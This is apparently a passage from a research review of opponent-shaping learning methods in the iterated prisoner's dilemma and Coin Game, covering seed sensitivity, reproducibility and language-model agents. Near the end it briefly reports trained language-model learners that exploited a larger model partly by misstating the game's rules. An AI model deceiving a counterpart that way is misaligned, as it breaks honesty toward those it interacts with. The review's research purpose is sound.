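These experiments suggest that shaping lets agents learn to reciprocate under a much wider range of conditions, and that it does not depend on fine tuning. In the standard game, with exact gradients and the same kind of random start, independent learners average −1.98 and LOLA pairs average −1.06. LOLA also does not need optimistic starting values, a shared table or unusually generous payoffs. Using different payoffs, Hutter found that cooperation is the most likely outcome across a tenfold range of look-ahead rates.

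The same experiments also show that the result holds only within a range of settings. Below that range, LOLA is effectively an independent learner. Above it, cooperation becomes less reliable or, for higher-order LOLA, learning fails. The limits of the range depend on the scale of the payoffs and, if steps are large, on the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues later showed that they also depend on how the policy is encoded. Someone who picked a look-ahead rate of 0.03 because small rates are usually safe would conclude that LOLA agents defect.

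Both readings fit the data. With LOLA, selfish gradient learners can reach reciprocity from most random starts in a game where independent learners almost never do. But predicting that a new pair of LOLA agents will reciprocate requires knowing that their look-ahead rate lies within the band for their game. None of these experiments varies the learning rate and the look-ahead rate separately to map that band for the standard payoffs.

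## Neural-network policies and larger games

In the experiments with exact gradients, a policy was usually five numbers, one for each situation that a memory-one player can face. Larger games have too many situations to list, so researchers use neural networks. A network can produce the same behaviour with many different sets of weights, and the choice of weights can determine whether opponent shaping leads to reciprocity.

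### Same behaviour, different updates

Zhao and colleagues built two networks that had different weights but cooperated with the same probability in every situation of the memory-one IPD. After one LOLA update each, with identical hyperparameters, the two networks had very different policies.

LOLA takes its step in the space of weights, and the effect of a weight on behaviour differs from one network to the next. Let $z$ list the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, let $J$ hold the derivatives of $z$ with respect to the weights, and let $g$ be the gradient of LOLA's objective with respect to $z$. A step with learning rate $\delta$ changes the weights by $\delta J^\top g$, so it changes behaviour by about

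$$\Delta z \approx \delta\, J J^\top g.$$

Two networks that behave identically can have different matrices $J$, and the same $g$ then moves them in different directions.

The partner's weights matter in the same way, because LOLA predicts a gradient step in those weights. If the partner's log-odds are a third of its weights, the predicted change in its behaviour is a ninth as large as with an ordinary table, so a look-ahead rate of 1 acts like a rate of about 0.11.

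Zhao and colleagues also changed the encoding of a plain table. Normally each weight sets the log-odds for one situation. In their modified table, the weight for CD (the agent cooperated and its partner defected) also enters the log-odds of the other four situations, multiplied by −2. Every policy is still available, including TFT. If $S$ is the sum of $g$ over those four situations, one update gives

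$$\Delta z_{CD} = \delta\,(g_{CD}-2S), \qquad \Delta z_s = \delta\,(g_s - 2g_{CD} + 4S)$$

for each other situation $s$. If the gradients in the four situations add up to a strong push towards defection, cooperation falls in all four together and rises after CD. The trained LOLA agents ended up in just this state. In the standard game they cooperated with probability 0.96 after CD and almost never otherwise. Since they also opened with defection, they hardly ever reached the one situation in which they would cooperate.

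### Penalising changes in behaviour

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), limits how far the agent's behaviour changes instead of how far its weights move. Agent 1 chooses its new policy by solving

$$\pi^1_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[V^1\big(\pi,\,\pi^2_{\text{new}}(\pi)\big) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D(\pi^1\,\|\,\pi)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones, averaged over situations, and $\beta_{\text{out}}$ sets the weight of this penalty. The partner's predicted policy $\pi^2_{\text{new}}(\pi)$ solves the same kind of problem for the partner, with penalty weight $\beta_{\text{in}}$. Because the formula depends only on behaviour, two networks that behave the same way get the same new behaviour, provided the problem has a single best solution.

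An ordinary gradient step solves a simplified version of this problem, which uses a linear approximation of the value function and penalises the squared distance between old and new weights. With both simplifications, POLA becomes LOLA.

Solving the full problem is usually impractical. For the memory-one IPD, Zhao and colleagues use outer POLA, which predicts an ordinary gradient step for the partner but solves the agent's own problem with many small steps. This removes most of the dependence on weights. In the test with two networks, the networks' policies were much more similar after this update than after a LOLA update, though not identical.

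### Memory-one results

In this version of the game, each player can pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor $f$ and split equally. Values of $f$ between 1 and 2 create a social dilemma, and $f=4/3$ gives the standard payoffs after rescaling and shifting. Zhao and colleagues trained 20 pairs at each setting and counted how many "found TFT" by the lenient cut-offs described earlier.

With an ordinary tabular policy, LOLA found TFT in every run at every tested $f$ above 1. With neural networks, it failed to find TFT at the lower values of $f$, and after the change of basis it never found TFT. Outer POLA found TFT with both tabular policies and neural networks, and kept most of its success after the change of basis. The table gives the average probabilities of cooperating at $f=4/3$.

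| Method | Encoding | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA | Changed basis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA | Table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA | Network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
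| Outer POLA | Changed basis | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

LOLA's cooperation rate of 0.41 after mutual cooperation is an average over 20 runs and probably doesn't describe a typical network. It fits a mixture in which some pairs learned something close to TFT and the others defected. All the networks started by cooperating about half the time in every situation, so only small differences in behaviour, or differences in weights, can have separated the two groups. The average also depends heavily on the payoffs, rising from 0.06 at $f=1.25$ to 0.88 at $f=1.4$, whereas LOLA with a table plays TFT at both values.

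Outer POLA's networks are lenient. After they cooperate and their partner defects, they cooperate again 45% of the time. But against a single policy with the networks' average cooperation probabilities, a partner would still earn less by always defecting than by always cooperating. Under the standard payoffs, it would earn about −1.93 per round in the long run by defecting and about −1.02 by cooperating.

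Zhao and colleagues report the settings that found TFT most often for each method and encoding, so these results are best cases. LOLA's failure after the change of basis is more convincing because it persisted despite tuning. The successes are harder to interpret, since the 20 runs don't show how often TFT would appear at settings chosen in advance.

Encoding also matters when an agent cannot inspect its partner's weights and must model the partner from observed moves. In a further experiment, LOLA agents with ordinary tables learned to reciprocate when they modelled their partner as a table or as a network, but when they modelled it as a table with a changed basis, they cooperated after only 23% of mutually cooperative rounds. POLA agents reciprocated with all three models.

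### Longer memory and the Coin Game

Zhao and colleagues then let the agents see the full history of play. The agents used recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of earlier rounds, and estimated their gradients from batches of 2,000 sampled games. Across 10 random seeds, LOLA pairs sometimes learned to reciprocate but often ended up always defecting. POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other and mostly defected against a program that always defects. The published curves show means with confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how many of the ten LOLA pairs defected.

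The contrast was sharper in the Coin Game, where cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. POLA agents scored close to the cooperative maximum against each other and close to zero against an agent that always defected, which is the best possible result against that opponent. LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect, and their training then became highly unstable. Zhao and colleagues tried eight look-ahead rates for LOLA (their "inner learning rates"), but none produced reciprocity more consistently. They don't state how many Coin Game runs they trained, each of which took about a day on one graphics processor.

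Foerster and colleagues had reported the opposite for LOLA in this game. About 80% of the coins that their agents picked up were of the agent's own colour, while indiscriminate agents would score 50%. The two results are not directly comparable, for several reasons that Zhao and colleagues list:

- The original code had bugs, including one that always awarded contested coins to the red agent. Zhao and colleagues fixed them, and say that they make the original results irreproducible.
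- The new experiments used LOLA-DiCE, a later way of estimating LOLA's gradients from sampled games.
- The sampled games were shorter, to save time and memory.
- The networks were larger and of a different recurrent type, which may have made them harder to train.

So neither the original result nor the re-run shows how LOLA would perform under the other's conditions. Some evidence suggests that LOLA-DiCE has trouble with the Coin Game even without a dilemma. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) left it out of its comparison because an earlier study had found no significant results with it in a simplified version of the game with a fully cooperative reward. If LOLA-DiCE can't learn when both players share the same reward, its defection in the full game may be due as much to noisy gradients as to a failure of shaping.

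### Defectors and stronger opponents

Two later methods drop the predicted gradient step. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent against a "detective", a second network that learns to respond as profitably as possible to the agent's current policy. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the partner chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. The agent can then influence its partner by changing how much each of the partner's actions earns.

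Both studies tested trained agents on the 3×3 Coin Game board. The table gives average rewards per step. The POLA agents were retrained with the released code for the Best Response Shaping (BRS) study.

| Agent | Runs | Against itself | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Fixed | 0.34 | −0.31 |
| POLA | 6 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| BRS | 3 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 10 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

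Agents trained with any of the three methods lose far less to a defector than an unconditional cooperator does, so they do respond to defection. Of the three, BRS agents cooperate best with each other but lose the most to a defector. Three runs are too few to tell how often training fails.

A constant defector is also a weak test, because it never searches for a better way to exploit the agent. The BRS study therefore added an opponent that uses tree search, simulating many continuations of the game against the agent before each move. This opponent cooperated fully with BRS agents. Against POLA agents, it defected some of the time and earned more than it would have by always cooperating. POLA had the best score against the constant defector, so a good score there doesn't guarantee that a partner does best by cooperating.

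In both studies, the researchers removed parts of the method to see what mattered. BRS normally trains its detective against earlier versions of the agent, with some noise added to their weights. Without the earlier versions and the noise, average performance was similar, but results varied more between runs. LOQA agents trained without self-play, or without a store of earlier agents, still reciprocated but did somewhat worse.

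In the IPD, LOQA's outcome also depends on when training stops. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that once two LOQA agents always cooperate, they rarely encounter defection, and further training makes them less likely to retaliate. This resembles the drift towards unconditional cooperation that Hutter found in independent learners.

### Larger boards

On larger boards, an agent needs more steps to reach a coin, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. The LOQA study trained three runs per method on boards from 3×3 to 7×7 and set thresholds for the rewards that trained agents earned with each other and against an agent that always defects. Every LOQA run met the strictest threshold on boards up to 6×6, and two of three met it at 7×7. No run of POLA or M-FOS, a method described below, met it on any board larger than 3×3.

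This probably overstates LOQA's advantage. The researchers tuned LOQA on the 3×3 board and then enlarged its batches for this experiment, while POLA and M-FOS kept the settings from their public code on every board. Even the strictest threshold on the 3×3 board requires a reward of only 0.1 per step between trained agents, less than a third of what unconditional cooperators earn. The experiment does show that LOQA's settings carry over to larger boards better than the others' do, which is useful to anyone who can't retune.

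### What happened when others ran the methods

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats a sequence of games as one larger game. In the version for small games, each move in the larger game is a complete policy for the next round of play, and the M-FOS agent learns which policies lead its partner to learn something useful. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly exploits independent learners when trained against them, but two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

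A high score in the Coin Game can be evidence of exploitation. In the original scores, M-FOS earned 44.26 against an ordinary policy-gradient learner but only 20.56 against another M-FOS agent.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, re-ran several of these methods before comparing them with their own. They wrote down almost every criterion for passing before running the corresponding check. The table gives the share of runs that passed. SHAPER is a simplified relative of M-FOS, and Reciprocator is the method from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*.

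| Method and game | Implementation | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA, IPD | Settings from the paper | 1 of 3 |
| LOQA, IPD | Settings from the released code | 0 of 3 |
| Advantage Alignment, IPD | Rebuilt from the paper | 0 of 6 |
| SHAPER, IPD | Settings from the released code | 1 of 3 |
| Reciprocator, IPD | Formula from the paper | 0 of 8 |
| Reciprocator, IPD | Released code | 8 of 8 |
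| M-FOS against a learner, Coin Game | Released code | 2 of 3 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS, Coin Game | Released code | 1 of 3 |

The threshold for success differs between methods, so these shares can't be used to rank them. Three runs are also too few to estimate a method's success rate reliably. A method that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight.

The Reciprocator result is harder to attribute to chance. The published formula and the released code gave opposite results in every run, so the outcome depended on the implementation rather than the seed. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which introduced SHAPER, points out a similar implementation detail in M-FOS, which averages across a batch of games at each update so that the agent has all the information it needs for shaping. The original M-FOS paper doesn't discuss this step in detail.

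Seeds mattered more for M-FOS in the Coin Game. With the released code, three runs of M-FOS against itself scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42. In Lee and colleagues' version of the game, which adds the option of staying still, the scores were 29.95, 25.98 and −3.48, and the first two beat the originally published score. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) trained a separate agent to reward and punish the players, and its results also varied widely across five Coin Game runs.

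Advantage Alignment raises the probability of an action that benefits both agents if their interaction so far has gone well. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, report state-of-the-art cooperation and robustness against exploitation across several social dilemmas. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. The six failed runs by Lee and colleagues are weak evidence against the method. They had no released code for the IPD experiment and had to guess the payoffs, so they tried two versions with three seeds each, and they may have missed a detail the method needs.

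Another problem with the Coin Game as a test is that agents can develop a modest preference for coins of their own colour without any shaping. Lee and colleagues tested Reciprocator by measuring how often its partner, an independent learner, picked up coins of its own colour. The partner met the threshold in all four runs, but two independent learners also met it in one of two control runs without Reciprocator. Lee and colleagues rightly call this check uninformative.

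The older results for small games replicated much more closely. With exact gradients, Lee and colleagues obtained average rewards of −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for independent learners, compared with the original −1.06 and −1.98. They also reproduced the memory-one results for outer POLA. Difficulties arise when agents learn from sampled games.

### Choosing the training partners

Other work keeps the learning rule the same and changes who the agents play against. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave agents long histories that contain traces of their partner's learning. They proposed that such agents come to cooperate by first learning extortion, which they discover when training against independent learners. An extortionist plays so that its partner's best response is to cooperate more, and then takes most of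 the gains. By their account, when two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

On this account, agents need both kinds of partner. Agents trained with Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of the method, for which no released code exists, learned to shape independent learners even faster than the original. But the reconstruction failed in the mixed population, the part that matters most for cooperation, where it scored 0.035 on a measure with a pass mark of 0.5.

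In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a simpler way to provide the mixture. Their agents play half of their games against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one policies drawn at random. They aren't told which kind of partner they have, so they have to work out its strategy during the game and adapt to it. Another agent can extort a partner that adapts, so this adaptation takes the place of the independent learner.

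The payoffs are the standard ones with 2 added to each. Two algorithms, including ordinary independent policy-gradient learning, converged to mutual cooperation across 10 seeds. Independent learners with the same payoffs nearly always defect when they train only against each other, so the change of partners made a large difference. The agents' cooperation was also conditional, since during training they mostly defected once they had identified a fixed partner that did not behave like TFT.

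Two ablations support this explanation. Agents trained only against other learners came to defect, and so did agents that received a label identifying their partner. With the label, an agent no longer has to infer its partner's strategy from the moves, so it loses the adaptation that makes it open to influence. For one of the two algorithms, the first result is harder to attribute to the change in partners alone, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the pretraining data.

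Seeds still mattered in one experiment, in which Weis and colleagues trained policy-gradient agents to extort an adaptive partner and then paired the extortionists with each other. Across five random initialisations, the pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers tuned the policy-gradient agents' hyperparameters separately for each experiment and report the best settings, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005.

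Bowen Baker of OpenAI changed the training distribution in a different way in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020). During training, each agent receives a random share of the other agents' rewards and gets only noisy information about who shares with whom. An agent that cannot tell how much its partner shares in its rewards has a reason to judge the partner by its actions. Aghajohari and colleagues note that Baker removes both the sharing and the noise at test time, so the agents are selfish. Baker reports that reciprocity emerges in the IPD and in more complex games.

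Best Response Shaping also uses shared rewards, though less visibly. Part of its training is self-play, in which the agent plays against a copy of itself. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games this is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. Training against the detective teaches the agents to retaliate, but they need self-play to cooperate with each other. With self-play, BRS agents learned TFT in a six-round IPD, in an experiment with 10 seeds. Without it, they learned to open with defection and then copy their partner, so two of them would defect against each other forever.

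### A learned update rule

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, uses training to find the learning rule. A network reads what happened in the last match and outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation. They train this network to maximise the agent's total reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, with partners that include copies of itself, independent learners and fixed strategies. They then freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from random starting policies.

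In the IPD, the rule worked reliably across five training seeds. Two agents that used it cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches and in 99.8% by the end. Agents with rules from different seeds did about as well together, so the cooperation doesn't depend on both players having the same rule.

Against an independent learner, the same rule produced exploitation. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed these lifetimes with the DUOS agent's final policy frozen from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The agent had shaped its partner by changing its own policy over time. Testing for rewards and punishments with frozen policies would miss this kind of influence.

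DUOS did not learn to shape its partners in the Coin Game. Its rule could only scale an ordinary policy-gradient step up or down there, and in all three training seeds it left the step almost unchanged, with multipliers between 0.99 and 1.00. The agents were effectively independent learners, and earned only 0.014 per step against each other. A variant that trained only in self-play, and credited both copies with their average reward, earned 0.075 per step. Lee and colleagues designed this variant after seeing the main results, and its objective rewards joint success, so its score is weak evidence about whether selfish agents would learn to cooperate.

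### Where the sensitivity went

Newer methods have reduced some of the sensitivity but shifted more of it to other choices. POLA offers the clearest improvement, since its outcome depends much less on how a network encodes a policy. The experiment with the changed basis isolates that effect well.

POLA still depends on look-ahead, but the penalty $\beta_{\text{in}}$ replaces the look-ahead rate. A heavier penalty means a smaller predicted change in the partner. In the full-history IPD, Zhao and colleagues got similar results with $\beta_{\text{out}}$ at 30, 100 and 200, but the results were more sensitive to $\beta_{\text{in}}$ and the inner learning rate, which together control the predicted change. They used a $\beta_{\text{in}}$ of 10 and an inner learning rate of 0.005 in that game, and 5 and 0.02 in the Coin Game. They expect more inner steps to reduce the sensitivity, but memory limits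 made this hard to test.

BRS and LOQA have no look-ahead rate, but they have many other settings. For BRS in the Coin Game, the researchers searched at random over eight settings with 32,000 possible combinations. For LOQA in the same game, the paper's main text gives a discount factor of 0.7 and a batch size of 8,192, but its appendix gives 0.96 and 512, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which pair produced the results.

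The choice of training partners now matters as much as any hyperparameter in the update rule. M-FOS exploits or reciprocates depending on whether it trains against independent learners or another M-FOS agent. BRS needs self-play to learn to cooperate on the first move, and Weis and colleagues' agents defect if they train without fixed partners. Sensitivity to partners is arguably better than sensitivity to the update rule, because a varied set of partners is easier to justify in advance than a look-ahead rate of 1, but someone still has to choose the partners. Weis and colleagues tested training with half fixed partners and with none, so it remains unclear how small the share can get before cooperation fails.

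## Language-model agents

A randomly initialised network gets a new starting policy with each new seed. A language-model agent's starting policy comes from its pretraining, its fine-tuning and the prompt that describes the game. Researchers usually start every run from the same model and prompt, so a new seed changes much less of the agent's initial state.

The training studies in this section freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. An adapter normally has no effect at the start, so all runs begin with the same probability of cooperating in each situation. The seed still determines which moves the agents sample and the random events in the game, so runs with different seeds diverge during training.

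The share of runs that reach reciprocity roughly estimates the size of its basin of attraction when each seed draws a new starting policy. If every run starts from the same policy, the share instead measures how often randomness in training leads agents from that policy to reciprocity. Five out of five runs ending in defection is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with another prompt or model.

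### The prompt as a starting point

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. Their prompt lists the payoffs and instructs the model to answer with one of two letters. To find partners with different starting policies, they computed the untrained model's probabilities for all 325 pairs of capital letters. The table gives the untrained model's probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma for the three pairs they chose.

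| Letters for cooperate and defect | First round | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| N and Y | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| I and X | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The game is the same in every row. With N and Y, the untrained model is twice as likely to cooperate after mutual defection as after mutual cooperation.

In the game of chicken, the letters used to label the actions affected which equilibrium the learners reached. Two independent learners played with S for swerving and G for going straight, and one of them also saw a count of earlier outcomes. In four of five runs, that learner ended up going straight while its partner swerved. When the partner used the letters N and M instead, the learner with the count swerved and its partner went straight in all five runs.

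A prompt can also leave agents with almost nothing to learn from. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the two actions in the prompt, both players cooperated in about 99% of rounds at the start. Only about five of the 500 rounds in a training cycle therefore contained a defection, and in some runs the policies never changed. The agents' high reward would look like learned cooperation, although training had taught them nothing. Learning started only after the researchers added a bonus for varied moves.

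Results can depend on wording in this way even when every repeat of an experiment agrees. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of a model play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas without further training. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round of all ten repeats, although the researchers sampled their moves at random. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but the models cooperated less uniformly when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

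Their cooperation did depend on the partner. It collapsed when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired any of the three with a smaller model that nearly always defects. Cooperation was also less uniform when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Under that prompt, one of the three averaged 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.75, on a scale from 0 for constant defection to 2 for constant cooperation. That spread suggests a few games stayed cooperative while most ended in defection.

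Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can also change the starting policy. *Coopshift* (2026) compares seven successive versions of one model, from the pretrained base to versions trained on conversation, mathematics and programming. It concludes that this later training amplifies a "memory curse", a decline in cooperation when agents see a longer history. The comparison uses five sampled games per version at each of two history lengths. Because it includes only one version per training stage, it can't show how much repeating a stage with a new seed would change cooperation.

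### Training two learners, and training a shaper

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each agent received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Two independent learners observed only the previous round and updated every 20 rounds. They ended in mutual defection in all five runs.

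The researchers then replaced one learner with a shaper, which uses a method related to M-FOS. The shaper receives running totals of all outcomes and updates only after its partner has updated five times. It earned 3.96 per round, while its partner earned 0.10. This is exploitation, since the partner could have secured 1 per round by always defecting.

The shaper also exploited partners that were less cooperative at the start. The letters in the table above produced partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Across five runs with each, the shaper earned 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98, and no group of partners averaged more than 0.07. However, the researchers tuned the shaper separately for each partner after finding that outcomes under default settings varied widely across seeds. PPO's clipping range, which limits how much the policy changes, was 0.2 for the most cooperative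 partner and 0.0001 for the least cooperative. The experiment therefore shows that a shaper can exploit each of the three partners when tuned for that partner, but it doesn't show whether a single configuration could exploit all three.

They also tested matching pennies, chicken, the stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma. Most experiments used five seeds. The chicken baseline, which had no shaper, used ten because each run settles on one of two equilibria and five runs would give a poor estimate of how often each occurs. The baselines for the stag hunt and the modified dilemma also used ten.

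The modified dilemma comes closest of these experiments to testing whether shaping can bring about cooperation. The shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and all five runs ended with both agents cooperating. Mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest possible payoff, so it no longer faced a dilemma. Its partner still did, because it would have earned more in any single round by defecting.

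### Does reinforcement learning remove cooperation?

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in three games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. In the other two, players divided items they valued differently, with or without exchanging messages first.

Each agent learned independently from its own reward, using a method that compares a game's return with the average return of other games that share the same random events. Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than the reward for mutual defection, then drifted down to it. In the game with messages, the agents shared their private information truthfully but still tried to take everything.

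Training with random game lengths made no noticeable difference, which suggests that the result does not depend on the incentive to defect in a fixed final round.

Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method mentioned in the previous section, prevented the collapse in most runs. Let $A^1_t$ be agent 1's advantage in round $t$, which measures how much better its return from that round onwards was than in comparable games. An independent learner reinforces its action in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

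$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

The added term reinforces actions that benefit agent 2 if the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has gone badly. The hyperparameter $\beta$ sets the term's strength, and at $\beta=0$ the agents are independent learners. In a test with three seeds, all runs without the term ended in defection and earned 1 per round, while the full method averaged 2.96.

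The trained agents also passed a demanding test of reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the opening round to a partner that always defected. In the game with messages, the researchers froze the agents from all eight seeds and trained new independent learners against them. These learners came to cooperate. Learners trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it, partly by misstating the rules.

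Training sometimes failed, even though all eight runs of each game began with the same Qwen model. One run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, and two runs in each of the other games ended at the reward for constant defection. In the division game without messages, the eight runs averaged 109.8, but that mean combines two runs at 82.5, the reward for constant defection, with six that must have averaged about 119.

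These failures may have been due more to the training software than to the game's incentives. In the poor runs, the probabilities the software computed while generating text came to differ from those it used for the updates. The updates became unreliable, and the models often stopped following the required answer format. When a run with small networks fails, the agents have usually learned to defect, but a language model's run can also fail because the model's language broke down.

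This method is also sensitive to a setting, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is too low, the agents become greedy, and if it is too high, they can increase the added term by making their own advantages negative. The researchers tried three values and chose the smallest that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in the division game without messages and 2 in the one with messages. Like LOLA's look-ahead rate, $\beta$ has a stronger effect when payoffs are larger. When the researchers applied Qwen's settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, in the game with messages, all three runs broke down.

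### When a seed is not a training run

Some studies report results over many seeds without training any agents on the game. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some of the ten players clean a river. All ten players run the same program. A separate AI agent edits the prompts, feedback and helper code that the language model receives, in this case to raise the total reward of the worst-off player.

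In one of these experiments, the same configuration gave the worst-off player 295 on one set of five seeds and 100 on another. These seeds set the random events in the games used to score a program. They are evaluation seeds, not training seeds, because no model's weights changed. The configuration includes instructions for writing a program rather than a finished program, so the model may have written new code for each test. The gap could come from different programs as well as different games.

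The second agent responded by raising the number of evaluation seeds from five to eight and then to twelve. With gaps this large, a search that keeps the highest-scoring configuration will sometimes keep one that was just lucky. The example is not evidence of how often selfish learners come to reciprocate, because the players have no separate interests, and Gallego describes the task as joint coordination.

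Fixing the seed does not make a language-model run repeatable. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model, prompted but not trained, contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. At temperature zero, each set of ten games with the same prompt contained 5.5 distinct records on average, although a model should always choose the most probable next word at that setting and so produce ten identical games. At a temperature of 0.7, the average was 6.6. The online service that ran the models accepts a seed but does not guarantee the same text.

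Two records count as distinct if even one of their 60 moves differs, so these figures don't measure how much the outcomes varied. But one changed move appears in every later prompt of that game, and if the agents were training, it would also change the next update.

The table shows what the repeats vary in each study, and whether the researchers also compared different prompts.

| Study | Trained on the game | What the repeats vary | Repeats per condition | Compared prompts |
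|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Yes | Training run | 5 or 10 | Yes |
| *Learning Robust Social Strategies* | Yes | Training run | 8, or 3 for tests of components | No |
| *Coopshift* | No | Sampled game | 5 per history length | Compared model versions |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | No | Sampled game | 10 or 15 | Yes |
| Gallego | No | Evaluation game, and possibly the code | 5 to 12 | An AI agent edited them |
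| Huynh and colleagues | No | Sampled game | 10 | Yes |

Only Garcia Segura and colleagues used both several training runs and several prompts, but their shapers learned to exploit their partners in the standard dilemma. The agents that learned to reciprocate all started from Qwen models and used one prompt format per game. It is unknown whether about six in eight runs would still succeed if the prompts were worded differently.

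## How many runs studies report and how they summarise them

When *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained Qwen models to divide items without exchanging messages, six of eight runs avoided the greedy outcome. That result is compatible with a true success rate from 35% to 97%. Other studies that use neural networks often have about eight runs or fewer, and many publish only an average, so readers can't tell how many runs ended in cooperation.

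### Run counts in published work

In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) added a "status-quo loss" to ordinary policy-gradient learning, so each agent learns partly from imagined games in which the last pair of moves repeats for up to ten rounds. The table compares their run count with those of other studies. It isn't a systematic survey, so it can't show what is typical of the field.

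| Study | Experiment | Runs | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barfuss and Meylahn | IPD, value tables | 1,000 | Share of runs at each strategy |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Isolated pairs of gradient learners | 1,000 | Share of pairs that cooperate |
| Letcher and colleagues | IPD, exact gradients | 300 | Mean with "shaded deviations"; 50 runs plotted |
| Bertrand and colleagues | IPD, shared table | 100 per setting | Share of runs that cooperate |
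| Schaefer | IPD, separate tables | 100 per setting | Share of cooperative pairs |
| Foerster and colleagues | IPD | 50 | Mean and standard deviation |
| Foerster and colleagues | Coin Game | 10 | Mean and standard error |
| Weng and Lee | 900 agents, one network | 30 per setting | Mean share of cooperative moves |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory-one IPD | 20 | Share of runs that find TFT |
| Zhao and colleagues | Full-history IPD | 10 | Mean and 95% interval |
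| Badjatiya and colleagues | IPD and Coin Game | 20 | Mean and standard deviation |
| Willi and colleagues | IPD | 10 | Standard error in figures, standard deviation in tables |
| Weis and colleagues | IPD, mixed partners | 10 | Mean and standard deviation |
| Weis and colleagues | IPD, paired extortionists | 5 | Mean and standard deviation |
| Baumann and colleagues | Coin Game | 5 | Results varied widely |
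| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Language models | 5, or 10 for some baselines | Mean and 95% interval |
| *Learning Robust Social Strategies* | Language models | 8, or 3 for tests of components | Mean, with failed runs described |
| Lee and colleagues | Re-runs of earlier methods | 3 to 8 in most checks | Number of runs that passed |

Studies tend to report fewer runs when each run takes more compute, even though those are the runs in which the seed affects more than just the starting policies.

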